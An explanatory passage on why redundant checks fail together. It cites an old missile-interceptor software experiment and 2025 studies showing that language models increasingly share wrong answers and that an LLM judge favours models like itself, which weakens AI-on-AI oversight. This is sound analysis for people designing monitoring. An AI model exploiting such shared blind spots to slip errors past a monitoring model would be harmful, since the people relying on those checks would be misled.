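(error rate of the first) × (share of its errors that the second also makes)

If two networks are each wrong on 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01% of cases. If the second network instead shares half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of cases, which is 50 times higher and only half the error rate of one network. The second network still helps, because the two disagree on about 1% of cases, and somebody can review those. But comparing their answers can't reveal the cases in which both give the same wrong answer.

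In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 programs that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile shared many errors. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. The programmers had worked separately, but many found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Language models have more in common than those programmers did, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.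 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues, also found in 2025 that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it.

Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that are both right appear to share an error, and this happens more often with accurate models. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the real overlap could be smaller than measured.

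Asking the same model several times gives even less protection, because voting removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to the car wash question in all 20 runs, so a vote would not have corrected it. A second check helps more when it works differently from the first, such as radar alongside a camera, or a written rule alongside a network. Even then, engineers have to measure how often both fail on the same cases, because some cases can be hard for both methods.

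That measurement takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that both networks are wrong together in less than 0.01% of cases, testers need about 30,000 cases with no shared errors, as many as they would need for one network with that error rate. A few thousand cases are enough to estimate two error rates of about 1%, but multiplying those rates does not establish that the networks are wrong together in only 0.01% of cases.
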